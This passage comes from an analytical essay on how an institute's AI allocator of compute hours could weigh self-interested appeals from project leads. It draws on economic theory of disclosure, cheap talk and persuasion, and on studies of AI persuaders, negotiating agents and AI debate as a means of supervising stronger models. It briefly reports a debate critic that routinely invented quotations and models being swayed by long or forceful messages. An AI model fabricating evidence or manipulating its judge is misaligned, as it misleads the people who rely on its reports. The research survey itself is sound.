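To test whether such differences could change who gets shortlisted, the researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. When everybody used the same model, random variation in the scores pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. In the worst pairing, the difference between the models pushed out another 1.8, roughly doubling the number of mistakes. All the extra mistakes hurt candidates whose letters came from the weaker model, and they would have no way of knowing why they were rejected.

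The evaluators mostly rewarded a close match with the wording of the job advertisement. They also favoured letters that were longer, easier to read and contained longer words. A lead's assistant could supply all of this by repeating the director's stated criteria at length, however the project was going. The gaps between writers were smaller when the evaluators also had a CV, which suggests that an allocator should read the usage logs alongside the appeals. But one evaluator, DeepSeek V3.2, favoured some writers more strongly once it had the CV.

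### AI persuaders against experts

An assistant can also argue back. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people paid to persuade. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings about 14 points more than a chat about something else did. Ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition 8.3. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

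In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were bad at spotting false claims.

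All the targets were people, so these results do not show that a lead's assistant could sway an AI allocator. An allocator has time to read 294 words and could check many of the claims against the logs. But Pagan and colleagues' evaluators also rewarded longer letters, so AI readers may respond to volume too. Among people, most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that would not help the institute, whose allocator decides within the week.

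The experiments apply more directly when the AI prepares the case and the director decides. One lead might then send the director a few lines between meetings, while another's assistant immediately answers every doubt with a page of claims.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

The institute could let the leads' assistants bargain over hours among themselves. Experiments with AI negotiators suggest that this would also reward the lead with the stronger model. In *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings, and Anthropic secretly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold the same item and paid $2.45 less when it bought, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

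The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one version of the market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred their results with Haiku. An institute that relied on complaints to detect an unequal contest might therefore not receive any.

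*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models in one family got better deals, both as buyers and as sellers, and that the seller's model made more difference than the buyer's. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models realized more of the possible gains from trade and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off.

A stronger assistant's advantage may come partly from asking for more to begin with, rather than from cleverer tactics. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this but did not reliably use it to get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the results. In *Project Deal*, Opus first asked $60 for a ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and got $35.

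An allocator that discusses terms with each lead in turn is partly bargaining, although unlike a buyer it has a duty to all the leads and cannot walk away from any of them. If the director runs the allocator on a small model to save money while the leads use the best available, the institute could end up in the same position as the people with Haiku.

### Why the allocator cannot discount a skill it does not know

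In the slanting model, the AI can subtract each lead's exaggeration because it knows what she wants and how costly lobbying is for her. Now suppose that these costs differ. Let *c* be the cost of lobbying for one lead, with 1 as the normal level. Her slant is now

*m* = *k* × *b* × φ / *c*,

where *k* is her stakes, *b* her disagreement with the allocator and φ the weight on the evidence. Halving her costs doubles her slant.

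Suppose one lead, Ana, wants a larger shift to short-term work and another, Beth, wants a smaller one. For each of them, stakes times disagreement is 0.5, and the weight on the evidence is 0.5. If slanting took both of them the normal effort, they would each slant by 0.25, or 25 hours, in opposite directions. But Ana writes easily and has an excellent assistant, so slanting takes her half the normal effort, while it takes Beth double. Ana therefore slants by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and Beth by 0.25/2 = 0.125.

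The AI assumes that their costs are equal, so it expects the two slants to cancel out and makes no net correction. But the evidence is off by 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 in Ana's direction, which moves the decision by half as much, 0.19, or about 19 hours. The AI makes this mistake even though it knows exactly what both leads want and favours neither. The error is small in one week, at 19 hours out of 1,000, but over a year it adds up to about 975 hours, nearly a full week's supply.

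The calculation assumes that Ana and Beth expect the AI to be right on average. If they both foresee its mistake, Ana has less reason to exaggerate and Beth has more. With stakes of 1 and a disagreement of 0.5 each, the tilt falls to about 12 hours.

The AI could correct the mistake if it knew how easily each lead can exaggerate. If it knows only that one of them has a much better assistant, but not which one, it has no reason to adjust in either direction. The best it can do is treat the unknown difference as extra noise. If the leads slant their reports as before, the best weight on the evidence falls from 0.5 to about 0.47, so true reports count for a little less too. The AI might learn from past forecasts who exaggerates most, but how easily Ana can exaggerate could change whenever she switches assistants.

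*Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market* (Wulf, 2009) models a similar choice at head office, which receives private reports that managers can distort and noisy public signals that they can't. The weight head office gives to each depends on how much managers lose by distorting their reports. The usage logs are the institute's public signal, and they become more valuable when the AI doesn't know how skilled each lead is.

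Skill has a larger effect when there is no evidence to weigh. Suppose Ana and Beth compete for 100 spare hours with equally good projects, and the AI divides the hours in proportion to how persuasive each appeal is. If each unit of Ana's effort persuades twice as well as Beth's, the contest formula predicts that they will put in the same effort, worth about 22 hours each, so Ana will get 67 hours and Beth 33.

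### Whether cheap AI help levels the field

AI help might remove the problem, because anyone can now get a well-written appeal for almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues' results give this some support. The researchers estimated how persuasive each of their human persuaders was, and none was clearly more persuasive than the AI. If Ana and Beth both left the writing to the same model, Ana's gift for argument would matter much less. In the slanting model, suppose the assistant brings the cost of slanting down to half the normal level for both of them. Each then slants by 0.5, so the slants cancel out and the tilt disappears.

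But an assistant may add to Ana's advantage instead of replacing it. Suppose it halves the effort each lead needs for a given slant, so that Ana needs a quarter of the normal effort and Beth needs the normal amount. Ana now slants by 1 and Beth by 0.25, and the tilt doubles from 19 hours to about 38. This could happen if Ana knows better what to ask the assistant for, or has more time to direct it.

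Which of these happens depends on whether the leads have equally good assistants and use them equally well. In Pagan and colleagues' paper, applicants with free models did worst, and in *Project Deal*, people with the smaller Claude got worse terms. Giving every lead the same assistant would remove that difference, but some leads would still use it better than others. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even with equal access, the company supplying the AI could favour one side by deciding what its models will argue for.

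Helping everyone lobby also has a downside for the institute. When Ana and Beth each lose half as much as normal from a given exaggeration, they exaggerate twice as much, and their combined loss from lobbying doubles from 0.0625 to 0.125 without changing the decision.

Equally persuasive appeals can also leave the allocator less well informed. A careful application used to take effort, and strong candidates were more willing to make that effort, so employers could judge candidates partly by the quality of their writing. Pagan and colleagues describe research by Galdin and Silbert on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for jobs. Widespread AI use made written applications nearly worthless as a signal, and employers hired high-ability workers 19 per cent less often. In a study by Wiles and Horton, giving AI to both sides of a labour market led to more applications but no better matches.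 If all four leads send equally polished appeals, the one with the best project may lose an advantage she deserved, unless the AI can tell from the logs that her project is better.

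## Learning from people who have a stake in the answer

The AI needs information from the four leads about their projects, but it can't just take their word for it. How much it can learn depends mostly on whether it can check their claims, and partly on whether someone with the opposite interest can respond.

### Silence as bad news

If the leads can leave facts out but cannot fake them, they may end up disclosing everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, shows how this can happen with an interested party, using the example of a salesman who may conceal what he knows about a product but may not misreport it. He credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, which economists call *unravelling*.

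Say a project lead has a test report showing how many extra hours her project could use well: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, all equally likely. She can show the AI the report or say nothing. The AI gives her as many hours as it expects her to use well, and she wants as many as she can get.

If the AI inferred nothing from silence, it would give a silent lead the average, 50 hours. Leads with 75 or 100 would then show their reports, so the AI could infer that a silent lead has 0, 25 or 50, which average 25. A lead with 50 would then do better to show her report, which would lower the average for silent leads to 12.5, so a lead with 25 would show hers too. Only a lead with 0 has no reason to show her report, so the AI gives silent leads no hours. It learns the truth in every case, even though every lead cares only about getting more hours.

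The argument needs the AI to know that a report exists. Suppose half the leads never ran the test and cannot prove it. Leads with 0 or 25 can now hide among them, and the AI's best estimate for a silent lead is

(0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 12.5) / 0.7 ≈ 39 hours,

where 0.5 is the chance that she never ran the test and 0.2 the chance that she ran it and is hiding a low result. A lead who honestly has no report gets 39 hours instead of 50 because others are hiding theirs. The director could fix this by having the software log every test.

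Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A lead with 20 past runs and room for three examples would choose her best three. An AI can read all 20, so it should ask for them.

### Rivals who can expose each other

Unravelling requires an allocator that treats silence as a bad sign, which a model trained to be agreeable may not do. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examine whether competition between the parties can make up for a lack of such skepticism. They find that a shrewd and well-informed decision maker may not need competing sources. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed one, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision maker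 is trying to serve the parties themselves.

Suppose ten facts bear on this week's shift, six in favour of a large one and four against. A naive AI that hears only from Ana, who wants a large shift, learns the six and finds the case overwhelming. If it also hears from Beth, who knows the same ten facts but wants a small shift, it learns the other four. It then has all ten, even though neither lead was candid and it didn't correct for their bias. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that this result requires somebody to want the truth known, whatever the truth is.

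Beth also has to be able to reveal it. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example of two drug companies that can each test only their own drug. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company tests, each sells to 25 per cent of customers. A company that tests alone sells to only 20 per cent, while its rival sells to 40, because customers who learn that the tested drug won't help them switch to the untested one. If both tested, each would sell to 34 per cent. Neither company tests, so competition leaves customers with less information than a cartel would. But if each company could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

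An AI would therefore learn more from the leads if they could see and comment on one another's usage logs. But it must not share what a lead tells it in confidence, such as a colleague's illness.

When preparing evidence takes work, a decision maker can end up worse off with two sources than with one, even if the two want opposite things. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, model people who hold separate pieces of evidence on the same question. A person with moderately good news may keep quiet to avoid the work, and accept that the decision maker will think a little too badly of her case. If somebody else is going to give evidence, she has even less reason to do the work, because she expects that evidence to pull the decision maker's opinion back towards the truth.

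The effect reverses when concealment has a downside for the person doing it, such as the risk of being discovered and punished later. A person hiding bad news then benefits from an overly favourable opinion, which the other person's evidence might correct. So the director has good reason to compare the leads' reports with the logs afterwards and to count omissions against the leads who made them. Reducing the burden of disclosure is less dependable, since Kartik and colleagues find that it can hurt the decision maker when there are several sources.

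### Claims that nobody can check

The logs may not record a lead's opinion of how much her project would gain from another 50 hours. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for a claim that costs nothing to make and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such a claim can still carry information, but the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

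Suppose the right number of hours for a lead is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and she always wants 10 more than that. The AI cannot believe an exact figure, because she would add 10 to it. It can believe "a little" if that means 0 to 30 and "a lot" if it means 30 to 100. It gives 15 hours for "a little" and 65 for "a lot", the middle of each range. A lead whose right number is exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 away from both answers, so she doesn't mind which she gets. A lead whose number is below 30 truthfully says "a little", because exaggerating would get her far more hours than she wants, and one whose number is above 30 truthfully says "a lot".

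Lecture notes from Columbia University derive the general rule, which is that neighbouring ranges differ in width by four times the disagreement. With a lead who wants too much, the ranges get wider as the numbers rise:

| Hours she wants beyond the right number | Most detailed report the AI can believe |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64 or 64–100 |
| 10 | 0–30 or 30–100 |
| 25 or more | Nothing |

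The leads in the earlier example wanted 50 hours more or fewer than was right. On these assumptions, nothing they said would be believable unless the range of possible needs was wider than 200 hours. An AI that asks such people for exact figures gets answers that look more precise than they are, and it would learn as much by asking whether they need a little or a lot. The table shows the best case, because the same model has another equilibrium in which the AI ignores everything the lead says, so she has no reason to say anything informative.

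Rivalry helps less when people make claims that can't be checked than when they present facts that can. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a theoretical result by Marco Battaglini that two rivals can reveal everything when the question has several dimensions. But in the laboratory experiment *Trust me* (2022), sellers with low-quality products tended to lie more when they competed. Buyers failed to allow for this and made much the same purchases as they did without competition.

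### True information chosen to persuade

A lead can also influence the AI without lying or hiding anything, by choosing what to measure. A 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the theory of this, *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a sender decides in advance what information to produce and a receiver knows exactly how the sender produced it.

Suppose 20 out of every 100 projects like Ana's succeed, and the AI grants a block of hours whenever success is at least as likely as failure. With no further information, it always refuses. A perfect pilot test would win Ana the hours 20 per cent of the time. She designs an easier one that all 20 good projects and 20 of the 80 bad ones would pass. Half of the 40 that pass will succeed, which is just enough for the AI to grant the hours. Ana therefore gets them 40 per cent of the time, and the AI is no better off than if she had run no pilot.

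Ana reports every result, so being sceptical of silence doesn't protect the AI here. The AI does better if the director chooses the pilot. The director could also commit the AI to a higher standard. If it granted hours only when success was at least 80 per cent likely, Ana would have to design a pilot that only five of the bad projects would pass. But the AI would have to stick to that standard even when a project had a 60 per cent chance of success.

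Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to test how well models persuade. One model tried to shift another's stance on a disputed claim taken from collections of human debates, in one round or several. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted the listener's stance substantially more, and they adapted what they disclosed during the exchange. Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by rewarding it for shifting the listener's stance. It became about as persuasive as large models, and it also became more persuasive with other listeners.

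A lead could therefore get a skilled advocate without a state-of-the-art model, if she could practise against something resembling the institute's AI. The listener in the main tests was another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a current allocator might be harder to persuade. The experiments were also looser than the theory, because in training the persuader had the facts before it wrote its message and didn't have to follow a method chosen in advance.

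### Two advocates or one investigator

The director could send a neutral person to gather the facts instead of relying on the leads, but Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that two partisans can do this better. They consider an employer who cannot see how hard anyone searches for information and can make pay depend only on the final decision. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, two advocates with opposing interests then either produce more information than one unbiased agent or cost less.

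Suppose a day's search for evidence in favour of a larger shift succeeds half the time, and so does a day's search for evidence against it. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the AI keeps last week's allocation. The director gives a neutral investigator a bonus whenever the allocation changes. After searching one side for a day, she has a 50 per cent chance of the bonus. If she spends a second day on the other side, the allocation changes only when exactly one search succeeds, which also happens 50 per cent of the time. The second day doesn't improve her chance of the bonus, so she stops after the first.

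Between them, Ana and Beth would look for evidence on both sides. If Beth is searching for evidence against a larger shift, Ana can raise the chance of that shift from zero to 25 per cent by searching for evidence in favour of it. Beth has the same reason to search.

This duplicates effort, since both leads have to master the same background, and it adds to the time they already lose to lobbying. Each will also keep quiet about anything she finds that helps the other. An AI can read the logs once for each side without being offered a bonus. The case for advocates is therefore weaker for facts in the logs than for facts that only people can find, such as whether a funder would accept a late report.

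The order in which advocates speak may also matter. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that consulting people with opposed interests publicly, one after another, is the only arrangement that is efficient, resists collusion and involves no unnecessary steps. It also needs no commitment, so it suits an allocator that cannot bind itself. But Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when people speak in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking the others into revealing more. Language models can also favour whichever text comes first or last. A compromise would be to collect all four requests at the same time, publish them, and then collect the leads' comments on one another's requests in the same way.

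### Debates between models

Researchers have tested whether opposed advocates help a judge by staging AI debates, in which two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. By 2024 the results were mixed. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

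The newer experiments are more encouraging when people judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge disputed statements about COVID-19 before and after questioning two GPT-4o debaters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. This is how often the judges were right, in per cent:

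| Judge | Experiment | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| People | Carro and colleagues | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Carro and colleagues | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Carro and colleagues | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Carro and colleagues | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Carro and colleagues | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. People in the second experiment started below 50 per cent because about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. Even after the debate, they did only a little better than a coin toss.

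A single adviser arguing for one answer did not help people in either experiment. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in the first and from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent in the second. The harm was greatest when the adviser was wrong and the person had been right, as only 49 per cent of those people kept their correct answer. An allocator that hears one lead in a private conversation is in a similar position, so it should hear the other side before promising anything.

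Several judges can do better than one if they vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the case afterwards did not raise it further. Among AI judges, discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven different models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, but did not improve panels of copies of one model. Forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Copies in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than copies in a mistaken minority switched to the right one. The director should therefore be wary of a committee of identical allocators that talks until it reaches a consensus.

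*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why AI judges benefit from debate only sometimes. One model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the first model defend its answer. The critic made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the judge mostly summarized what the critic had said.

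Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If the same holds for the leads, the AI could save everyone time by letting each of them comment once on the others' requests and then closing the discussion. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a less clear result. An additional turn was more useful when the judge was too weak to solve the problem alone, but the experiment also produced a critic that routinely invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. To catch invented quotations, the institute's software could check every quotation from a log or another lead's message against the original.

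### Where argument fails

All these debates matched a model against itself or a close equal, but Ana may have a much better assistant than Beth. Gentzkow and Kamenica's theory likewise assumes that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. When debaters are unequal, the winner may simply be more persuasive.

Debate also works only when the question has a right answer. The leads can usefully argue about whether a run will finish by Friday, but evidence can't settle whether the institute should forgo a result this month for a better one in three years. Arguments can clarify what the institute would give up with each choice, but an AI that let the more convincing debater decide how much the future matters would be replacing the director's priorities with a claimant's.

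The AI therefore has to sort what the four leads tell it before deciding how to use it:

| What a lead tells the AI | Whether the AI can check it |
|---|---|
| "My run crashed on Tuesday." | Yes, in the usage logs |
| "Our deadline has moved by two weeks." | Yes, if she forwards the notice |
| "We need 120 more hours." | Partly now, from the run's progress, and better once it has finished |
| "The result will change the field." | Not in time to help |
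| "Long-term work matters more." | No, because this is a question of priorities |

For the first two, the AI should ask all four leads the same questions so it notices when an answer is missing. It should ask again before counting silence against anyone, because a lead may be on leave or may not have realized that the fact mattered. It can treat the estimate of 120 hours as a rough range and later compare it with the hours the run used. It should give little weight to praise for the project's importance from someone who badly wants the hours.

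### People who are not in the conversation

The leads disagree about the shift, but they may all want the same thing on other questions. Suppose the director reserves 50 of the 1,000 weekly hours for new projects. All four leads would gain if the AI released those hours, and none has a reason to mention the researcher who arrives in January and will need them. Milgrom and Roberts's remedy for a naive decision maker therefore fails. Public advocacy also fails, because it relies on people with opposed interests.

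The four leads' agreement proves little because they share an interest, though the AI might take it as strong evidence since they usually quarrel. In the slanting model, their exaggerations now add up instead of cancelling out, so an AI that took all four reports at face value would err by about 25 hours in their favour on average.

Others don't write to the allocator either: junior staff whose lead writes on their behalf, the technician who needs idle machines for repairs, and people outside the institute who would use the results of its long-term work. The director could assign a second AI to argue for them. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that this advocate would add little if it were no better than the allocator at spotting a bad request. That might well be the case if both worked from the same logs, so the advocate would need information of its own. It could ask the technician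 about next month's repairs and write to new researchers before they arrive.

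## Rules that make lobbying pay less

Even if an AI checks every claim it can, leads still have a reason to slant the claims it can't check. A rule reduces this slanting if it lowers a lead's stakes, her disagreement with the allocator, or the weight the allocator gives her evidence. Firms lower the stakes by staying small or paying weaker bonuses, and they lower disagreement by pursuing a narrow strategy that their managers can agree on. Refusing to hear claimants lowers the weight given to their evidence. Powell notes that each of these measures has a drawback. A small, narrow firm passes up profitable work, and managers on weak bonuses have less reason to try hard.

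The director could end the quarrel over the weekly shift by hiring only leads who do short-term work, but then the institute would do no long-term research. She has more freedom to change how much is at stake in the decision and how much weight lobbying gets.

### Limiting access

In the earlier example with four leads, the institute's total loss is 0.375 when the AI reads everything and 0.5 when it reads nothing, so closing the inbox would be a mistake. Powell finds that refusing to hear claimants is worthwhile when they care a great deal, disagree strongly with the decision maker, and have little to add to what she already knows.

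The director could restrict lobbying without banning it, for example by limiting each message to 50 words. Powell treats such a policy as extra noise in the evidence. Suppose the limit doubles the variance of the noise, from 1 to 2. The AI's best weight on the evidence falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the loss from lobbying falls from 0.125 to 0.056. But the loss from imperfect decisions rises from 0.25 to 0.333, so the total loss rises from 0.375 to 0.389 and the institute is slightly worse off. A limit on repetition is safer, since the fifth copy of a request gives the AI almost no new information. The director could allow each lead one message a week, and another only if something has changed in the usage logs.

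Better evidence from a source that the leads can't influence reduces both the AI's uncertainty and its reliance on the leads. Powell mentions firms that hire outside consultants, whose findings make the decision maker less dependent on her own staff. If an independent forecast halved the AI's initial uncertainty, the best weight on the leads' evidence would again be 1/3, but the total loss would fall to 0.222. However, outsiders know less about the work and charge for learning it. The institute already has some independent evidence in its logs, and improving them would help it more than restricting messages.

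Restrictive rules can look worse than they are. Powell discusses surveys by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, who found that firms with apparently bad management practices also performed worse. One explanation is that bad practices harm firms. Another is that firms with the most internal conflict both perform poorly and need the most rigid rules, in which case relaxing the rules would make them perform even worse. So a director who notices that harmonious institutes have open-door policies should not assume that those policies made them harmonious. Powell acknowledges that some firms may also have made a mistake.

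### Putting less at stake

The director could guarantee each lead 200 hours a week and let the AI allocate only the remaining 200. In the slanting model, the loss from lobbying is proportional to the square of the stakes. If the guarantee halved what each lead stood to gain or lose, the loss would fall from 0.125 to 0.031. In a contest among equals, the effort wasted on lobbying shrinks in proportion to the prize. Four leads who together spend the equivalent of 75 hours competing for 100 hours would spend 30 competing for 40.

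Guaranteed hours don't adjust as needs change, though. A lead whose project is between experiments might leave her machines idle while another project's run waits. The guarantee should therefore cover only the hours each project almost always uses, and unused hours should return to the common pool automatically.

Dividing the power to decide can also reduce the damage from lobbying. Powell compares a firm where two managers control one decision each with a firm where one manager controls both. If the managers care equally, the total slanting is the same in both firms. But when control is divided, each manager slants a little, which displaces only unimportant work. When one manager controls both decisions, the other does all the slanting and neglects more valuable tasks. For example, a slant of 2 by one person causes a loss of 2, while slants of 1 by two people cause a combined loss of 1.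 At the institute, the AI could set the split between long-term and short-term work, and the leads on each side could divide their own hours. This would work badly if the two parts needed close coordination.

### What a fixed weight is worth

An allocator can also read every message but deliberately change its allocation less than the evidence justifies. The weight of 0.5 is best once the messages have arrived, because by then the leads have finished lobbying. But each lead chooses her slant beforehand and would slant less if she expected a lower weight. The following figures are an illustration based on Powell's model, not his results.

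Suppose the director can fix the weight φ in advance. The total loss is then

½ × [(1 − φ)² + φ²] + ½ × φ².

The first part is the loss from imperfect decisions, and the second is the loss from the four leads' lobbying. The sum is smallest at φ = 1/3, where each lead's slant falls from 25 hours to about 17. This cuts the loss from lobbying from 0.125 to 0.056. The loss from imperfect decisions rises only from 0.25 to 0.278, so the total falls from 0.375 to 0.333.

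Once the week's messages are in, however, the AI can make a better decision by returning to a weight of 0.5, because it knows that each lead has slanted by 17 hours and can subtract that amount and use the rest of the evidence fully. If the leads foresee this, they slant by 25 hours again and the total goes back to 0.375. The institute gains from the lower weight only if the leads are sure that the AI will keep to it.

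Commitment matters much more when lobbying is cheap. Suppose the leads' AI assistants reduce the cost of any given slant to a tenth. At a weight of 0.5, each lead now slants by 250 hours instead of 25. The cost of slanting rises with its square, so each lead loses ten times as much as before, even though each hour of slant is cheaper. The total loss rises to 1.5, three times what the institute would lose by ignoring the leads altogether. The best fixed weight falls to 1/12:

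| Weight on the evidence | Total loss at the normal cost of lobbying | Total loss at a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, the best once the messages are in | 0.375 | 1.500 |
| 1/3, fixed in advance | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 1/12, fixed in advance | 0.427 | 0.458 |
| 0, with the inbox closed | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At a weight of 1/12, the AI barely responds to messages, so the institute does only slightly better than it would if the AI ignored them entirely. The incentive to abandon the rule is also about six times as strong as at the normal cost, because returning to a weight of 0.5 would cut the loss from imperfect decisions from 0.424 to 0.25.

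These results depend on the assumption that the effort of slanting a request rises smoothly, with no ceiling. A real lead can't exaggerate by 250 hours if her project has never logged more than 200. Suppose checking the logs would expose any slant above 30 hours. If slanting took a tenth of the normal effort, all four leads would slant by 30 hours with almost no effort, and the institute's total loss would be 0.268. The institute would then do better than if lobbying were harder. A director worried about AI-written appeals may therefore get more from a check that limits how far a claim can stray from the record than from telling the allocator to distrust everyone.

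### Whether an AI can keep to a rule

Firms have several ways to resist the temptation to drop a rule once it has discouraged lobbying. Powell mentions executives who place themselves far from the people who want their attention, or who decide before the useful information arrives.

An AI looks easier to hold to a rule than a person is. The director can publish its instructions, keep them the same from week to week, and let the leads see any change. The AI also has no career that a disappointed lead could damage. But instructing it to "give the leads' evidence a weight of one third" does not fix the weight, because a language model has no setting for it, and long or forceful messages may still move the AI further. It would be safer for the AI to estimate the right allocation and for ordinary software to move a third of the way from the usual number towards that estimate. A lead could still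 influence the estimate, but not the one-third weight.

The director can still change the instructions, so lobbying may move from the AI to her. A lead who knows that the rule gives short-term work 400 hours has little reason to lobby the AI, but a strong reason to lobby the director before she revises the rule. This could be an improvement, because people would argue about a general rule once a quarter instead of about their own share every week. It could also be worse, because a favorable revision is worth more to a lead than one week's hours. The director could partly address this by committing to announce changes a month before they take effect, so that a lead with a deadline on Friday would gain nothing from lobbying her this week.

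Fixed rules also need exceptions. The director can write some in advance and tie them to events that the software can verify. If the logs show a crash, for example, the unused hours could go to the next project in a published queue. The AI would then base these exceptions on verified events rather than on pleas. Some emergencies will still be unforeseen, so somebody must be able to override the rule.

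Claimants can also game criteria they know. If the AI gives hours to the teams that finish the most runs, a lead can split one long run into ten short ones. If it favors runs with early deadlines, leads will come up with early deadlines. The criteria that are hardest to manipulate, such as seniority, are often the least related to merit. A sensible compromise is to publish the criteria and fix their weights in advance, but check a random sample of runs for tricks such as splitting.

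### Hiding who will decide

Another way to reduce lobbying is to keep claimants from knowing who will make the decision, one form of *masking*. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this with two provincial governments in China, covering 3,785 college graduates on two-year contracts as township clerks, teachers and nurses. Most wanted a permanent post, which about 40 per cent eventually get. Each had two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader, and needed a satisfactory assessment from one of them.

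In September 2017 the researchers told two thirds of the staff which supervisor, chosen at random, would evaluate them. They told the remaining third that their evaluator would be drawn at random at the end of the cycle. Nobody told the supervisors who the evaluators were. In June 2018 the researchers collected ratings of each employee from both supervisors and up to five colleagues. The colleagues' ratings did not count towards promotion, so the staff had little reason to seek their colleagues' favour.

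Each employee's evaluator was chosen at random from two supervisors, so the two should have given about the same ratings on average. But when staff knew which supervisor was their evaluator, the evaluator rated them 0.24 standard deviations higher than the other supervisor did. There was no such gap when staff did not know. The researchers did not tell colleagues who the evaluator was, and colleagues correctly expected that supervisor to be the more favourable one only when the employee knew.

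Staff also seem to have worked better when they did not know who would evaluate them. Colleagues rated them higher, by about as much as they rated graduates of four-year colleges above graduates of three-year colleges, and more often placed them in the top tenth of the organization. The supervisor who was not the evaluator also rated them higher, while the evaluator's rating hardly changed. Their pay was 2.3 per cent higher, and the difference came from performance bonuses because basic pay was fixed. Among nurses, who earn much of their bonus from night shifts, the gap was 6.2 per cent, equivalent to nearly six extra shifts a month.

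The gap was almost the same among the more than 65 per cent of evaluators who did not know their role until they had given their ratings, so it probably did not arise just because evaluators who knew their role were kinder. About a quarter of the staff dropped out of the sample, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but masking did not affect how many left.

The experiment also suggests how some favouritism arises. Evaluators rated staff from their own home town more highly, but only when the staff knew who the evaluator was. Evaluators always knew where the staff came from, so a simple preference for people from home should have appeared even when the staff didn't know who was evaluating them. De Janvry and colleagues infer that staff found it easier to influence an evaluator from their home town. If so, an allocator can end up favouring people it had no initial preference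 for.

It is less clear how much of the influence was flattery. Staff who knew their evaluator did more of the tasks he assigned and improved most in the areas he valued. This was real work, though perhaps not the work the government most needed. They were also more likely to name the relationship with their supervisor as the hardest part of the job, which the 2021 draft took as evidence of favours and flattery. A 2022 summary with the same title by BFI, a research institute at the University of Chicago, called the evidence suggestive because the researchers could not observe such behaviour directly. It took no strong position on how common the behaviour was. The abstract of the published version, by de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), mentions redirected work as part of the influence but not flattery. The evidence that masking improved performance does not depend on how much of the influence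 was flattery.

### Masking when everyone knows the model

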